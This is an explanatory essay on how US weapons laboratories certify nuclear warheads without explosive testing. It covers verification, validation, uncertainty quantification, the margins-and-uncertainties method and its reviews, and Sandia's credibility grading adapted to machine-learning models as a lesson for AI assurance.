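# Certifying nuclear weapons without test explosions as a model for AI assurance

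## How the United States vouches for warheads it does not explode

The United States keeps a stockpile of nuclear warheads but no longer tests them by exploding them. Between 1945 and 1992 it carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests, 928 in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Since then its weapons laboratories have assessed the warheads using computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, records of old tests and the judgment of experienced designers. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy.

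AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. People who work on it face a similar difficulty, because they have to vouch for systems whose most dangerous behavior they cannot simply provoke and watch. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, and Sandia have looked to the weapons laboratories' methods for help.

### The moratorium and the stewardship program

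On October 2, 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that temporarily halted underground tests and left his successor to decide whether to ask Congress to resume them. On July 3, 1993, Bill Clinton announced that he had decided against resuming them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), he acknowledged that more tests would have had advantages for safety and reliability, but he called the existing weapons "safe and reliable" and argued that a test ban would help stop the spread of nuclear technology.

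The 1992 law no longer prohibits American nuclear tests. It banned them after September 1996 only until a foreign state tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so since. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty does not prohibit them either, because the Senate rejected it in 1999. The moratorium is therefore a policy that each president has chosen to continue. Explosive testing remained suspended as of October 2026, although President Trump had threatened to resume it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by the head of a group that campaigns for the test ban.

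Clinton's 1993 decision created a technical problem because warheads change over decades. Explosives and plastics age, plutonium decays, and technicians replace parts with new ones that differ slightly from the originals. Designers had once been able to settle doubts about such changes by exploding a sample. Clinton set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program by presidential directive so that scientists could instead understand the physics well enough to predict the effects. Testing remained a fallback, and since 2022 government policy has been that NNSA should be able to explode an existing weapon, with limited instruments, within 36 months of an order.

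Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) supplies the program's predictions. It develops the simulation codes, runs the supercomputers for them, and funds work to determine how far the results can be trusted. At Livermore, according to the laboratory's page *Credibility*, verification and validation staff take regular official releases of the codes from the teams that write them, assess the codes' accuracy, and keep archives so that others can trace and reproduce the calculations behind a certification.

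### The yearly letters

All of this work contributes to an annual written judgement. Michael Bernardin, a former head of weapons physics at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says in the laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence* that assurance used to come largely from weapons testing and now comes from the annual assessment.

*Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* (2026), a section of the U.S. Code, requires the director of each laboratory to assess the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type for which he or she is directly responsible. The commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, must do the same from the military side. Each official must report by December 1 whether any underground test is necessary to resolve a problem found in the assessment. If so, the official must name the specific tests and explain why nothing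 short of a test would work. Each report must list tests that would be useful but not necessary, and disclose anything that hampers the official's ability to judge. The laboratory directors must also state whether their scientific tools are adequate for the job.

Laboratory directors have a conflict of interest when they assess warheads that their own laboratories designed. Congress therefore requires every director to appoint a "red team", with experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The director must summarize and discuss the team's findings in the report. NNSA may also set up a "dual validation team" of weapons experts from outside the laboratory in charge of a warhead. This team gets all the surveillance and underground test data, does its own calculations and pursues its own experiments.

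The secretaries of energy and defense may attach comments, but they must give the reports to the president "without change" by February 1, and the president must forward them to Congress by March 15. The submissions are classified, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in the letters. They can read the rules of the procedure and occasional public statements, such as the NNSA administrator's remark in August 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test.

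### Verification

A simulation can go wrong because the computer solves the equations badly or because the equations describe the world badly. The laboratories investigate these faults separately. Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly; validation means checking, against experiment, that a model describes the real world well enough for a stated use. Ferguson (2023), in *Wholistic VVUQ and Increasing Verification & UQ Activities*, draws the line by the standard of comparison: mathematics for verification, experiment for validation. (VVUQ is the laboratories' abbreviation for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, or UQ, taken together.)

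Verification usually starts from the grid. A computer cannot follow a pressure wave at every point in a piece of metal, so the code divides the metal into cells and calculates one set of values for each. This introduces an error, which ought to shrink as the cells do. For a sound method on a fine enough grid the error *E* follows the rule

*E* ≈ *C* × *h*^*p*

where *h* is the spacing of the grid, *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of convergence. Halving *h* divides the error by 2^*p*, so *p* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the old error and the new one. Mathematicians can work out from the design of the algorithm what *p* should be. The test is to run the code on a problem with a known exact solution, halve the spacing a few times, and see whether the expected *p* comes out. Here are two codes, both of which should converge at second order:

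| Grid spacing | Error, code A | *p*, code A | Error, code B | *p*, code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.08 | | 0.08 | |
| *h*/2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| *h*/4 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Code A passes. Each halving cuts the error by a factor of four, and log₂ 4 = 2. Code B gets the same first two results, but its last step cuts the error only from 0.02 to 0.015, a ratio of 1.33, and log₂ 1.33 is about 0.4. Its answer on the finest grid is still its best so far, so someone who looked only at the size of the error might miss the problem that the rate reveals. One possible cause is a programming mistake, which can leave an error that refinement doesn't remove and that dominates once the other errors have shrunk. Another is that the grid is still too coarse for the rule to hold, and the 2 from the first step was luck. Refining again helps to distinguish these causes, because *p* returns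 to 2 if the grid was too coarse, while a fall toward zero makes a bug the likelier explanation. The expected order also depends on the problem, since many second-order methods drop to first order at a shock wave.

Exact solutions exist only for simple problems. Ferguson, Rider and Kupresanin (2023), in *Holistic, Hierarchical VVUQ as the Scientific Method for PSAAP*, a white paper for NNSA's university partners, point to a public software package that collects them. Nobody has the exact solution for a whole warhead, so the analyst has to estimate the error from the simulation's own results. Suppose three successive grids give 1.08, 1.02 and 1.005 for some quantity. The changes between them are 0.06 and 0.015, their ratio is 4, and so *p* is again 2. At second order, the remaining error is about a third of the last change, or 0.005, so the fully refined answer is near 1.000. Specialists call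 this solution verification, to distinguish it from the code verification in the table. It gives an error bar for one calculation, provided that the grids are already fine enough for the rule to hold.

### Validation

A code can pass every such test and still solve the wrong equations. The material model may be poor, or the physicists may have left out a process that matters. Only measurements that the modelers have not already used to calibrate the code can expose these errors.

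Most models of complicated physics contain numbers that theory does not supply. Modelers calibrate these numbers by adjusting them until the simulation matches some data. That match is not evidence that the model is right, because the modelers adjusted the numbers to produce it. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it will pass exactly through any two points, even if they come from a curve. A third point that was not used to fit the line can show that the line is wrong. The danger in a weapons code is that two errors can cancel. If the code overstates one effect and a tuned factor understates another, the simulation will match the old test but give a wrong result when a new part or an aged material changes only one of the effects.

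In practice, calibration and validation are hard to keep separate. Ferguson and colleagues place validation after calibration but remark that the two "are often similar activities". The laboratories are short of the data that matter most because there have been no new full nuclear tests since 1992, and every old test that a modeler uses for tuning leaves one fewer for checking.

They work around the shortage by building up evidence in layers. The bottom layer consists of experiments on a single effect, such as how much a metal compresses under a known shock. A model of that effect has to match the results before anyone combines it with other models. The next layers are tests of several effects together, and then non-nuclear experiments on larger assemblies, in which real explosives drive a metal that stands in for plutonium. Subcritical experiments use actual nuclear material but never reach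 a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the moratorium permits them. The United States had conducted 34 by August 2025, and NNSA planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The top layer consists of the archived underground tests, which provide the only data on complete nuclear explosions.

The higher layers are more realistic but less informative about causes. A laboratory can repeat a single-effect experiment many times and vary one thing at a time, whereas an underground test from the 1970s gives a handful of measurements, taken with the instruments of the day, with every effect mixed together. Working upward from separately tested parts also leaves fewer "knobs", as Ferguson and colleagues put it, to adjust at the end to get the right answer.

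The weak point is the step between layers. The same white paper warns that conclusions from small experiments may not hold in large ones, and that the dominant error can change from one layer to the next. An algorithm that works well on simple problems may break when a larger simulation couples it to other physics. Subcritical experiments, by definition, stop before the nuclear explosion begins, so the laboratories depend on theory, related laboratory experiments and the archive for what happens after that point.

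Validation experiments have uses other than certifying warheads. On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to validate models of the signals from underground explosions (NNSA, 2026). The models are meant to help detect foreign nuclear tests, particularly those in a large cavity that muffles the shock. If their predictions matched the measurements, that would support using them for detection, but it would provide very little evidence about whether an American warhead works.

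### Uncertainty quantification

Verification and validation produce a list of known imperfections, such as a grid error of a certain size, a material property known only within a range, or scatter in the experimental data. Uncertainty quantification means identifying such sources of error in a prediction and estimating their combined effect.

The sources of uncertainty are of two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation, such as differences between manufactured parts. More measurement will describe the variation better but not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, a physical constant has one true value that the laboratories know only roughly, and a better experiment would narrow the range.

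To estimate how errors in the inputs affect the result, an analyst first finds how strongly the result responds to each input. In an invented example, a device has a predicted output of 100 units. Raising the density of a component by 1 percent raises the output by 3 units, and raising its thickness by 1 percent raises it by 1 unit. If density varies by 1 percent from part to part and thickness by 2 percent (both as standard deviations), they contribute 3 and 2 units of uncertainty. Independent contributions add as squares, so the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 units. Density therefore deserves more attention, even though thickness varies more.

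That shortcut works only when the response is close to a straight line. Otherwise, the analyst draws a random value for each input from its range, runs the simulation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty. A large weapons simulation is too slow to run that many times, so analysts commonly fit a fast approximate formula to a limited number of runs and sample from the formula instead, which adds its own error. Ferguson and colleagues note that a more detailed physics model may need such a fine grid and so much computer time that analysts cannot do enough runs to study its uncertainty.

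Analysts need to handle epistemic uncertainty separately from variation between parts. Suppose that in the same invented case a poorly known constant could shift the output of every device by up to 10 units in either direction. The constant is the same for all devices, so the whole stockpile centers somewhere between 90 and 110, and individual devices scatter by about 3.6 units around that center. An analyst who blended the two kinds of uncertainty would get one broad distribution, which would wrongly suggest that some devices do badly and most do well. The difference matters because spare warheads protect against a few bad units but not against an error that every warhead shares. A careful analyst therefore repeats the sampling for different values of the constant and reports a family of distributions.

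Experts often have to judge how wide such a range should be, because any data that could settle the question would already have narrowed it. Sampling also cannot reveal a process that nobody put into the model. In slides on the subject, Ferguson notes that expert judgement "is not going away".

A laboratory director cannot decide what to write in the annual letter from the uncertainty alone, however complete and honest, because how much uncertainty is tolerable depends on how far the weapon is from failure. If the device in the example needs an output of 50 units to work, a central estimate anywhere from 90 to 110 is good enough, and an expensive experiment to pin down the constant would not change that conclusion. If the device needs 88 units, the same calculation is alarming. The laboratories devised a further method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), to compare the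 uncertainty with the distance from failure.

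## Comparing margins with uncertainties, and what reviewers found

Engineers have long designed structures to carry more than the greatest load they expect. QMU applies this practice to each step of a nuclear explosion that could fail. Analysts estimate the step's margin, which is the distance between the expected condition and the point of failure, and compare it with the uncertainty. Livermore and Los Alamos began developing the method in 2001. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006), written in 2003 by two senior weapons managers at the laboratories, proposed it as a common basis for certification.

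### The watch list

The work starts with a "watch list" of ways a warhead could fail. In most modern warheads, a nuclear explosion in one part, the primary, drives a larger one in another, the secondary, so one possible failure is a primary too weak to drive the secondary. Other failures begin with cracked explosive, corroded metal, worn detonators or a new manufacturing process. To compile the list, experts work down a tree of the weapon's functions, decide what each function needs, and choose quantities that would reveal a problem.

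Livermore's analysts concentrate on failures of this sort. Analysts at Los Alamos start with the timeline of the explosion and mark its critical points. At each point they place a performance gate, a step the system must pass for the next step to work, and specify the range of values within which they can show that the weapon will pass.

Neither approach covers a failure that nobody has imagined. Goodwin and Juzaitis called these unknown unknowns the most daunting issue and warned that, based on past experience, the laboratories should expect a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They recommended studying the surprises from old nuclear tests and bringing in outside panels and red teams. In one refurbishment, one group drew up the watch list and another refurbished the warhead. This separation helps more against wishful thinking than against gaps in knowledge that all weapons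 experts share.

### Gates and cliffs

JASON, a panel of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed QMU for NNSA in 2004. Its report, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), uses the example of a gasoline engine to explain why weapons need a special method.

A spark ignites the fuel in a cylinder only if the spark's energy, *x*, is above some threshold. Above that threshold, the energy the burning fuel releases, *R*, is almost the same however strong the spark is. Ignition is a gate, and the region around the threshold is a cliff, because a small drop in *x* there causes a large drop in *R*.

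The usual shortcut for propagating errors multiplies the uncertainty in an input by the slope of the output:

δ*R* ≈ (d*R*/d*x*) × δ*x*

The formula fails in the engine because the output is not close to a straight line. Suppose the threshold is 70 units. Sparks of 100 and 75 units release almost the same energy from the fuel, and the curve is nearly flat at both values, so the formula gives almost no uncertainty in the output. But a shortfall of 10 units stops the engine if the spark is 75 units and makes no difference if it is 100. Adding further terms to the formula helps little, because the series converges slowly or not at all near a threshold like this.

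The usual alternative is to sample the inputs at random, but this requires a simulation that is accurate at the cliff, and Eardley and colleagues cautioned that weapons simulations begin to break down there. Laboratory staff told the panel that a cliff is probably near when a simulation's results start to become chaotic. This is a useful warning, but it does not give a failure rate.

QMU therefore compares distances on the input side. JASON's definition of the margin is

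*M* = *x*₀ − *U* − *x*th

where *x*₀ is the value when everything works as designed, *U* is the uncertainty and *x*th is the threshold. If the normal spark is 100 units, the threshold 70 and the uncertainty 10, the margin is 20 and *M*/*U* is 2.

Others define the margin as *x*₀ − *x*th, leaving out *U*, as the National Research Council did in *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a review that Congress requested. The same engine then has a margin of 30 and an *M*/*U* of 3. The two versions of the ratio always differ by 1, so readers need to know which definition a reported *M*/*U* uses.

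### What the ratio leaves out

Even with one definition, the ratio means little until the analyst explains what *U* represents. Every row of this table has a normal spark of 100, a threshold of 70, a *U* of 10, and an *M*/*U* of 2 by JASON's definition.

| Meaning of *U* = 10 | Chance that the spark falls below 70 |
|---|---|
| Absolute limit on the shortfall | 0 |
| Two standard deviations of a Gaussian | about 1 in a billion |
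| One standard deviation of a Gaussian | about 0.13 percent |
| Half-width of a Lorentzian | about 10 percent |

A Gaussian is the usual bell curve. A Lorentzian also has a single central peak, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no finite standard deviation. Its half-width is the distance from the center to the point where the curve has fallen to half its peak height. The Lorentzian is an extreme case, but long tails are common enough in practice. Eardley and colleagues described them as the chance that something is "broken". For example, measurements of a thousand healthy spark plugs would give a bell curve but wouldn't show how often a plug fouls.

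There is too little data on the nuclear parts of a weapon to establish the shape of the tails, so experts estimate it from simulations and their own judgment. The National Research Council found that the laboratories had not agreed whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. In the table, that choice alone changes the chance of failure by a factor of more than a million.

The threshold is also uncertain. The Council's *U* is the sum of how far the input might fall below its estimate and how far the true threshold might lie above its estimate. If the engine's threshold could be as high as 75, *U* rises from 10 to 15, and the ratio as the Council defines it falls from 3 to 2.

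The ratio also does not separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. In the Council's hypothetical example, one analysis finds that 90 percent of devices will work, and another finds a 90 percent chance that every device will work. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 percent in the first case but leaves it at 90 percent in the second. For such reasons, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) objected to treating QMU as a set of numbers in their Sandia white paper, *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*. A decision maker who sees only the ratios cannot tell how the analysts arrived at *U* or how much judgment they used.

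The Council did consider *M*/*U* useful for tracking one weapon over time. If analysts calculate the ratio the same way each year, many of the ambiguities stay constant, so a decline is still informative. Analysts can use it, for example, to decide when to replace a bottle of gas that is losing its strength.

### An attempt at a guarantee

Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008), in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*, tried to turn the ratio into a firm limit on the chance of failure. They first showed why tests alone would not be enough. Their formula requires about 23,000 tests to establish with 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than 1 percent of the time. The formula is very cautious, since a standard calculation requires only 459 tests if all succeed. But 459 is still more than two-fifths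 of all the nuclear tests the United States ever carried out, across all its designs.

Their method relies on a model instead. The margin *M* is the average performance minus the threshold. The uncertainty *U* is what they call the diameter of the system. To find it, the analyst takes each input in turn and looks for the largest change in output that this input alone can cause over its full range, whatever the values of the others. The diameter is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. A theorem known as McDiarmid's inequality then gives

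probability of failure ≤ exp(−2(*M*/*U*)²)

An *M*/*U* of 1.52 guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 percent, and 2.63 guarantees at most one in a million. The shape of the tails no longer matters, because the inequality holds for any distribution of the inputs within their ranges.

To use this method, the analyst must know the range of each input, and the inputs must be independent. The simplest version also requires a known average performance and an exact model. If the average is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from repeated runs and reduce the margin to allow for sampling error. An imperfect model is a more serious problem, because the analyst must add a second diameter to *U* for how much the gap between model and reality can vary. Measuring that diameter requires running the model and the real system with the same inputs, and repeating the experiment to expose inputs that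 the model omits. For a complete warhead, these experiments would be nuclear tests. Scovel and Steinwart (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, showed how to estimate unknown diameters from samples, but the analyst still has to collect those samples.

The formula can also give a weaker guarantee than simple addition. Suppose the average output is 100, the threshold is 70, and each of three inputs can change the output by at most 10. The diameter is √300, or about 17.3, and the formula limits the chance of failure to 0.25 percent. But failure is impossible, because the three inputs together can change the output by at most 30, which can't take it below 70. With 100 inputs that each change the output by at most 1, the formula gives the stronger guarantee. The worst case is now far below 70, but the formula limits the chance of failure to about 1 in 65 million, because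 so many independent inputs are very unlikely to go wrong together.

Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, gave a general proof that a system typically needs the equivalent of at least 11 equally influential inputs to guarantee a failure rate below 0.5 percent with a smaller margin than the worst case requires. The computer models that Wallstrom had examined at Los Alamos often had only three or four. Wallstrom added that QMU in its original form amounts to the worst-case method, because it treats the uncertainty *U* as an absolute limit. That method suits systems that engineers can build with very large margins, but for many systems the necessary margins are unattainable.

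Owhadi, Scovel and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, took a more flexible approach. Their method calculates the best possible bounds on the chance of failure from whatever assumptions the analyst is willing to state. Sometimes those assumptions are too weak to determine whether the chance of failure is acceptable.

### JASON's verdict and the record of expert error

JASON judged QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the failure modes the laboratories studied, *M*/*U* was between 2 and 10. In at least one case the ratio was unsatisfactory, so designers changed the weapon component, accepting a small loss of margin elsewhere.

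The people using QMU did not agree on what it was. Managers described it as a way to set priorities and explain the laboratories' work to outsiders. Scientists disagreed about whether statistics were fundamental to it. Senior designers worried that their younger colleagues would trust simulations over test data, while some of the younger ones feared an endless search for "impossibly quantitative answers to ill-posed questions". The panel agreed with those who saw QMU as a management tool. It argued that statistics could not be the core of QMU because the old tests were too few, and not diverse enough, to support statistical conclusions about particular functions of a weapon. It asked the laboratories for an authoritative definition of QMU and a formal process to identify every failure mode and cliff.

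Estimates of margins depend on the judgment of the people who make them, and JASON proposed judging those people by their record. NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was 1 or 2 in 100. For nuclear weapons, the panel asked how often a test had surprised its planners, either because the yield differed from the prediction or because a test that should have had no nuclear yield produced one. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, it estimated that this had happened in about 24 of some 1,200 tests, or 2 percent. (With the official count of 1,054 tests, the figure would be 2.3 percent.) The panel did not go through the records itself. JASON suggested that a historian from outside the weapons program do so and that the result be public.

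The 2 percent estimate could be too high or too low. The rate may be lower for weapons now in the stockpile, because some tests deliberately explored uncertain designs and because these weapons have had more testing and analysis than earlier generations. But the estimate came from the laboratories' own people, and the designers who made those predictions could learn from the next explosion, which their successors cannot do. JASON considered 2 percent acceptable because the systems that command and deliver the weapons are less certain than that.

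### Management and the missing total

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, was more critical of NNSA than of the method. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) identified four management failings. NNSA's plans did not bring together the research that QMU depended on. Its milestones conflicted, since one document set completion by 2010 and another scheduled work until 2014. It did not require annual technical reviews or formal confirmation that the laboratories had met a milestone. It also could not measure progress. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 percent complete in 2004, but its officials could not show the basis for that figure.

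GAO also found that the laboratories used the method differently. Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode of one warhead. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate one, partly because the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. Officials at both laboratories said that Sandia, which can test many of its parts, did not do QMU at all. But Sandia's officials said they had long used their own version. Goodwin and Juzaitis had required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly", and GAO noted that they never defined the word.

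NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively and that GAO had given them too little credit, though it accepted the need for an agreed technical approach. Its officials also defended the differences, arguing that two laboratories that reach the same answer by different routes give more confidence than one. That is a fair argument for using different calculations, but not for using the same word for different quantities. The National Research Council later similarly welcomed the variety of methods and asked for common definitions.

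QMU does not give the probability that a whole warhead will work, which a president deciding about testing would presumably want to know. An NNSA advisory council reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for calculating that probability from the separate margins and uncertainties. Officials at Livermore and Los Alamos told GAO that they did not try to calculate it and only checked that each critical margin was larger than its uncertainty.

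A weapon can pass the check at every gate and still be more likely to fail overall than at any single gate. If it has ten gates and each has a 0.13 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 1.3 percent. Analysts who check each gate separately also assume that it only matters whether the weapon passes, not how. Eardley and colleagues accepted this as a sensible start but warned that how a weapon passes one gate may affect the next. Analysts would then have to follow the uncertainties from beginning to end, which undermines the idea of a gate.

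The National Research Council took evidence in 2007 and 2008 and called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". It also found that the laboratories had not identified all the gates, or finished applying the method to those they had identified. Most of their work on uncertainty consisted of varying a code's inputs and watching the output. They did not in practice estimate the error from the simulation grid, so they could mistake a numerical error for a fault in the physics. To match the old tests, they adjusted four "knobs" that together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. They also had no settled way to combine the uncertainties into a total, even if they could estimate each one.

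Experts have to fill these gaps with judgment, and the Council expected this to continue for the foreseeable future. It saw no other way to decide whether a code that had matched past experiments would be equally accurate on a new one. It therefore treated retaining experienced designers as a technical requirement of QMU.

### How close is close enough

The proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead raised the question of whether the laboratories could certify a warhead that nobody had ever exploded. NNSA wanted new designs that would be easier to build and maintain and have larger margins than the existing missile warheads, whose designers had sought the greatest yield for the least weight. The government later cancelled the program.

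The laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test explosion, according to the National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program*, if its design was sufficiently "close" to ones that had worked in past tests. They would have to show that the warhead rested on well-understood physics and resembled successful designs in the ways that mattered, and fill any remaining gaps with non-nuclear experiments. The Council strongly preferred a design that lay between two tested ones to one that lay beyond them. It also wanted *M*/*U* ratios above about 3 at all gates at once, since a change that strengthens the primary, for instance, can reduce the margin against an accidental nuclear explosion.

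The Council pointed out that the United States had used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first, and that its designers had predicted the yield to within a factor of two. This precedent supports the claim that an untested weapon can work, but it is weaker support for certification, because an error that large would be unacceptable today.

The laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness. The Council mentioned statistical candidates such as the Mahalanobis distance, which compares two sets of characteristics after adjusting for how much each characteristic normally varies. A distance alone is not enough because direction also matters. In the engine, sparks of 90 and 110 units are equally far from the tested value of 100, but the weaker one is closer to the cliff at 70. The Council suggested checking any proposed measure against past warheads that behaved unexpectedly and the changes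 that fixed them.

Scovel and Steinwart devised a mathematical test that uses data from a related system to certify one that nobody can sample, but the analyst must still first set a limit on how much the two systems' performance can differ. Estimating that limit from data requires samples from both systems, and for a new warhead there would be none.

The Council advised making the experts' case easier to challenge. It recommended that the laboratories bring in retired designers and perhaps British experts, with their own codes, early enough to influence the design. It also suggested that the designers predict abnormal behavior and then run an experiment to see whether it occurs. Unlike another success at a safe distance from a cliff, a correctly predicted failure would be evidence that the designers know where the cliff is.

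## Sandia's attempt to grade machine-learning models in the same way

A margin calculated from a simulation is worth little if nobody has checked the code or compared its results with experiments. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) gave Sandia a way to record how much of that checking its staff had done. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) is a table with six rows, one for each kind of evidence, which assessors grade from 0 to 3. Sandia has since tried to adapt the table to machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from data.

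### Six grades for a simulation

Two of the six elements cover how closely the model's geometry matches the real object and how far its formulas rest on physical law instead of fits to data. The other four are code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification, which here includes finding out which inputs matter most.

The level a project needs depends on the stakes and on how heavily the decision relies on the simulation. Level 0 rests on personal judgment and suits an early scoping study. Level 1 suits preliminary design, and level 2 suits work that helps qualify a part for use. Level 3 is for decisions such as certification, when the case depends mainly on simulation rather than on tests of the complete system.

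The uncertainty element shows what an analyst has to do to earn a higher grade. In the earlier example, the device's density and thickness vary, and its output also depends on a poorly known constant.

- At level 0, the analyst runs the simulation with the best available values and perhaps tries a few "what if" cases.
- At level 1, the analyst varies all three inputs but reports one combined spread, which mixes differences between devices with ignorance about the constant. The analyst may simply assume that every input follows a bell curve and is independent of the others.
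- At level 2, the analyst keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart, measures how strongly the output responds to most of the inputs, and estimates the error from running only a limited number of cases. Some colleagues review the work.
- At level 3, the analyst also examines whether the equations themselves could be wrong and what happens if the device operates outside the range of past experiments. No significant assumptions remain, and independent reviewers check the analysis.

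A project's grades for validation and uncertainty can each be at most two levels above the lower of its two verification grades, because a code with unknown numerical errors may match an experiment by luck.

The grades describe the evidence about a simulation, not the accuracy of its predictions. In an example from Oberkampf and colleagues, analysts discover that variation in weld strength has a large effect on a component. Their uncertainty grade rises from 0 to 1, although the predictions are no more accurate. A simulation could reach level 3 on validation if thorough experiments showed that it was badly wrong. Users of the table commonly misread a rising grade as rising accuracy, so Oberkampf and colleagues insisted on assessing the evidence before asking whether it was good enough for the project. The grades also don't show whether the weapon itself meets its requirements.

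They also advised against averaging the six grades, which they compared to estimating a chain's strength by averaging the strengths of its links. They expected managers to want a summary anyway, and recommended always giving the lowest and highest grades along with the average.

This table gives a 0 for physics to a "fully empirical" model, one that consists only of a statistical fit to data. A neural network trained on data alone would therefore get the lowest grade in that row, however well it predicted.

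### Few tests and costly errors

The weapons laboratories want machine learning largely because it is fast. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) sets out the ASC program's plans. It reports that surrogates, learned models that stand in for a slow simulation, have produced answers up to a thousand times faster with only a limited loss of accuracy. Designers could then explore many more options.

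But training a sufficiently detailed model may take tens of thousands to millions of examples, far more than the old nuclear tests can supply. ASC plans to make up the shortage with simulated data, but a network that learns from a simulation will also learn the simulation's mistakes. Errors are also unusually serious in this field because the laboratories and factories often make small numbers of unique parts, and the failure of any one can be catastrophic.

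Until researchers have dealt with problems such as bias and unexplained predictions, the strategy therefore requires anyone who uses AI for high-consequence decisions either to restrict it to validated solutions or to keep a human in the loop. It does not set a standard for either condition. Restricting AI to validated solutions requires an agreed way to decide when a learned model is validated. A human reviewer protects against errors only if they can recognize a wrong answer, which is hard when nobody can explain how the network arrived at it.

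More recent announcements repeat the commitment to human review without adding detail. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that its staff developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. According to a statement in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), the project kept "human judgment firmly at the center", and the vehicle completed two successful test drops from 32,000 feet. NNSA can test such a vehicle by dropping it, so it has less need to trust the AI that helped design it than it would with a warhead.

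### What changes when a computer learns the model

*Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) presents Sandia's adaptation of the PCMM for scientific machine learning, which means learned models that replace, supplement or imitate scientific simulations. Sandia's *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* gives a question for each element of a slightly different version. The table below combines the two.

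| Element for a simulation | Element for a learned model | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the cases that matter? |
| Physics models | Domain awareness | What known facts must the model respect, and does it? |
| Code and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Is the software sound, and how large are the errors in its solutions? |
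| None | Explainability | Can the model's users understand its results? |
| Validation | Validation | Do predictions match data that were not used in training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | What uncertainty remains, and how much of it could more work remove? |

Data come first because they play the role in a learned model that physics plays in a simulation. A biased sample will produce a biased model. For example, people from different groups may go to the hospital at different rates even when they have the same symptoms, so a model trained on hospital records could misjudge how a disease is spreading.

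Validation transfers easily to machine learning because any model can be tested by comparing its predictions with measurements that were not used to build it. However, machine-learning researchers often test a model on examples withheld at random from the same collection as the training data. This shows how well the model handles familiar cases, but Sandia often needs predictions beyond the range of its data. The word "validation" can also mislead, because machine-learning developers usually choose between versions of a model using a "validation set", which the weapons laboratories would call calibration.

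Methods for uncertainty carry over for much the same reason. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project that trained models to classify signals from tests on stockpile components. The team aimed to separate unavoidable noise in the signals from uncertainty in the model, so that it could direct its sampling and computing toward the uncertainty it could reduce.

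Verification is much harder to transfer to machine learning. A model learned only from data has no underlying equation to solve, so analysts cannot run the convergence test used on simulation codes. The model's error may well fall as the network or dataset grows, but analysts generally have no expected rate to compare it with, so they cannot use the rate to detect a fault. Engineers can still check the software for bugs, but a model can be poor even when the software that trained it is correct.

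According to the best-known theorem in the field, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a limited range, as closely as desired. Acquesta and Portone (2021), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Universal Differential Equations to Learn Missing Dynamics*, warned that this is not sufficient in practice. The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but training may not find it. Training adjusts the network's numbers in small steps and can get stuck where every small change makes the fit worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

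In *Scientific ML for National Security*, Oldfield (2023) suggested that Sandia might reconsider the term "verification" for machine learning. Sandia would still need the evidence under a new name. If Sandia kept the original limit on grades, a learned model with a 0 for verification could get no more than a 2 for validation or uncertainty, one level below what certification requires.

The main addition is explainability, for which Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024) proposed four levels in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*. Level 0 requires no explanations. At level 1, developers explain some individual predictions or the model's overall behavior. At level 2, they do both and assess whether the explanations are sound. Level 3 requires comprehensive explanations and reviewers from outside the institution. Developers may use a model that nobody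 can interpret directly, but as the stakes rise they must give stronger reasons for preferring it to a simpler one.

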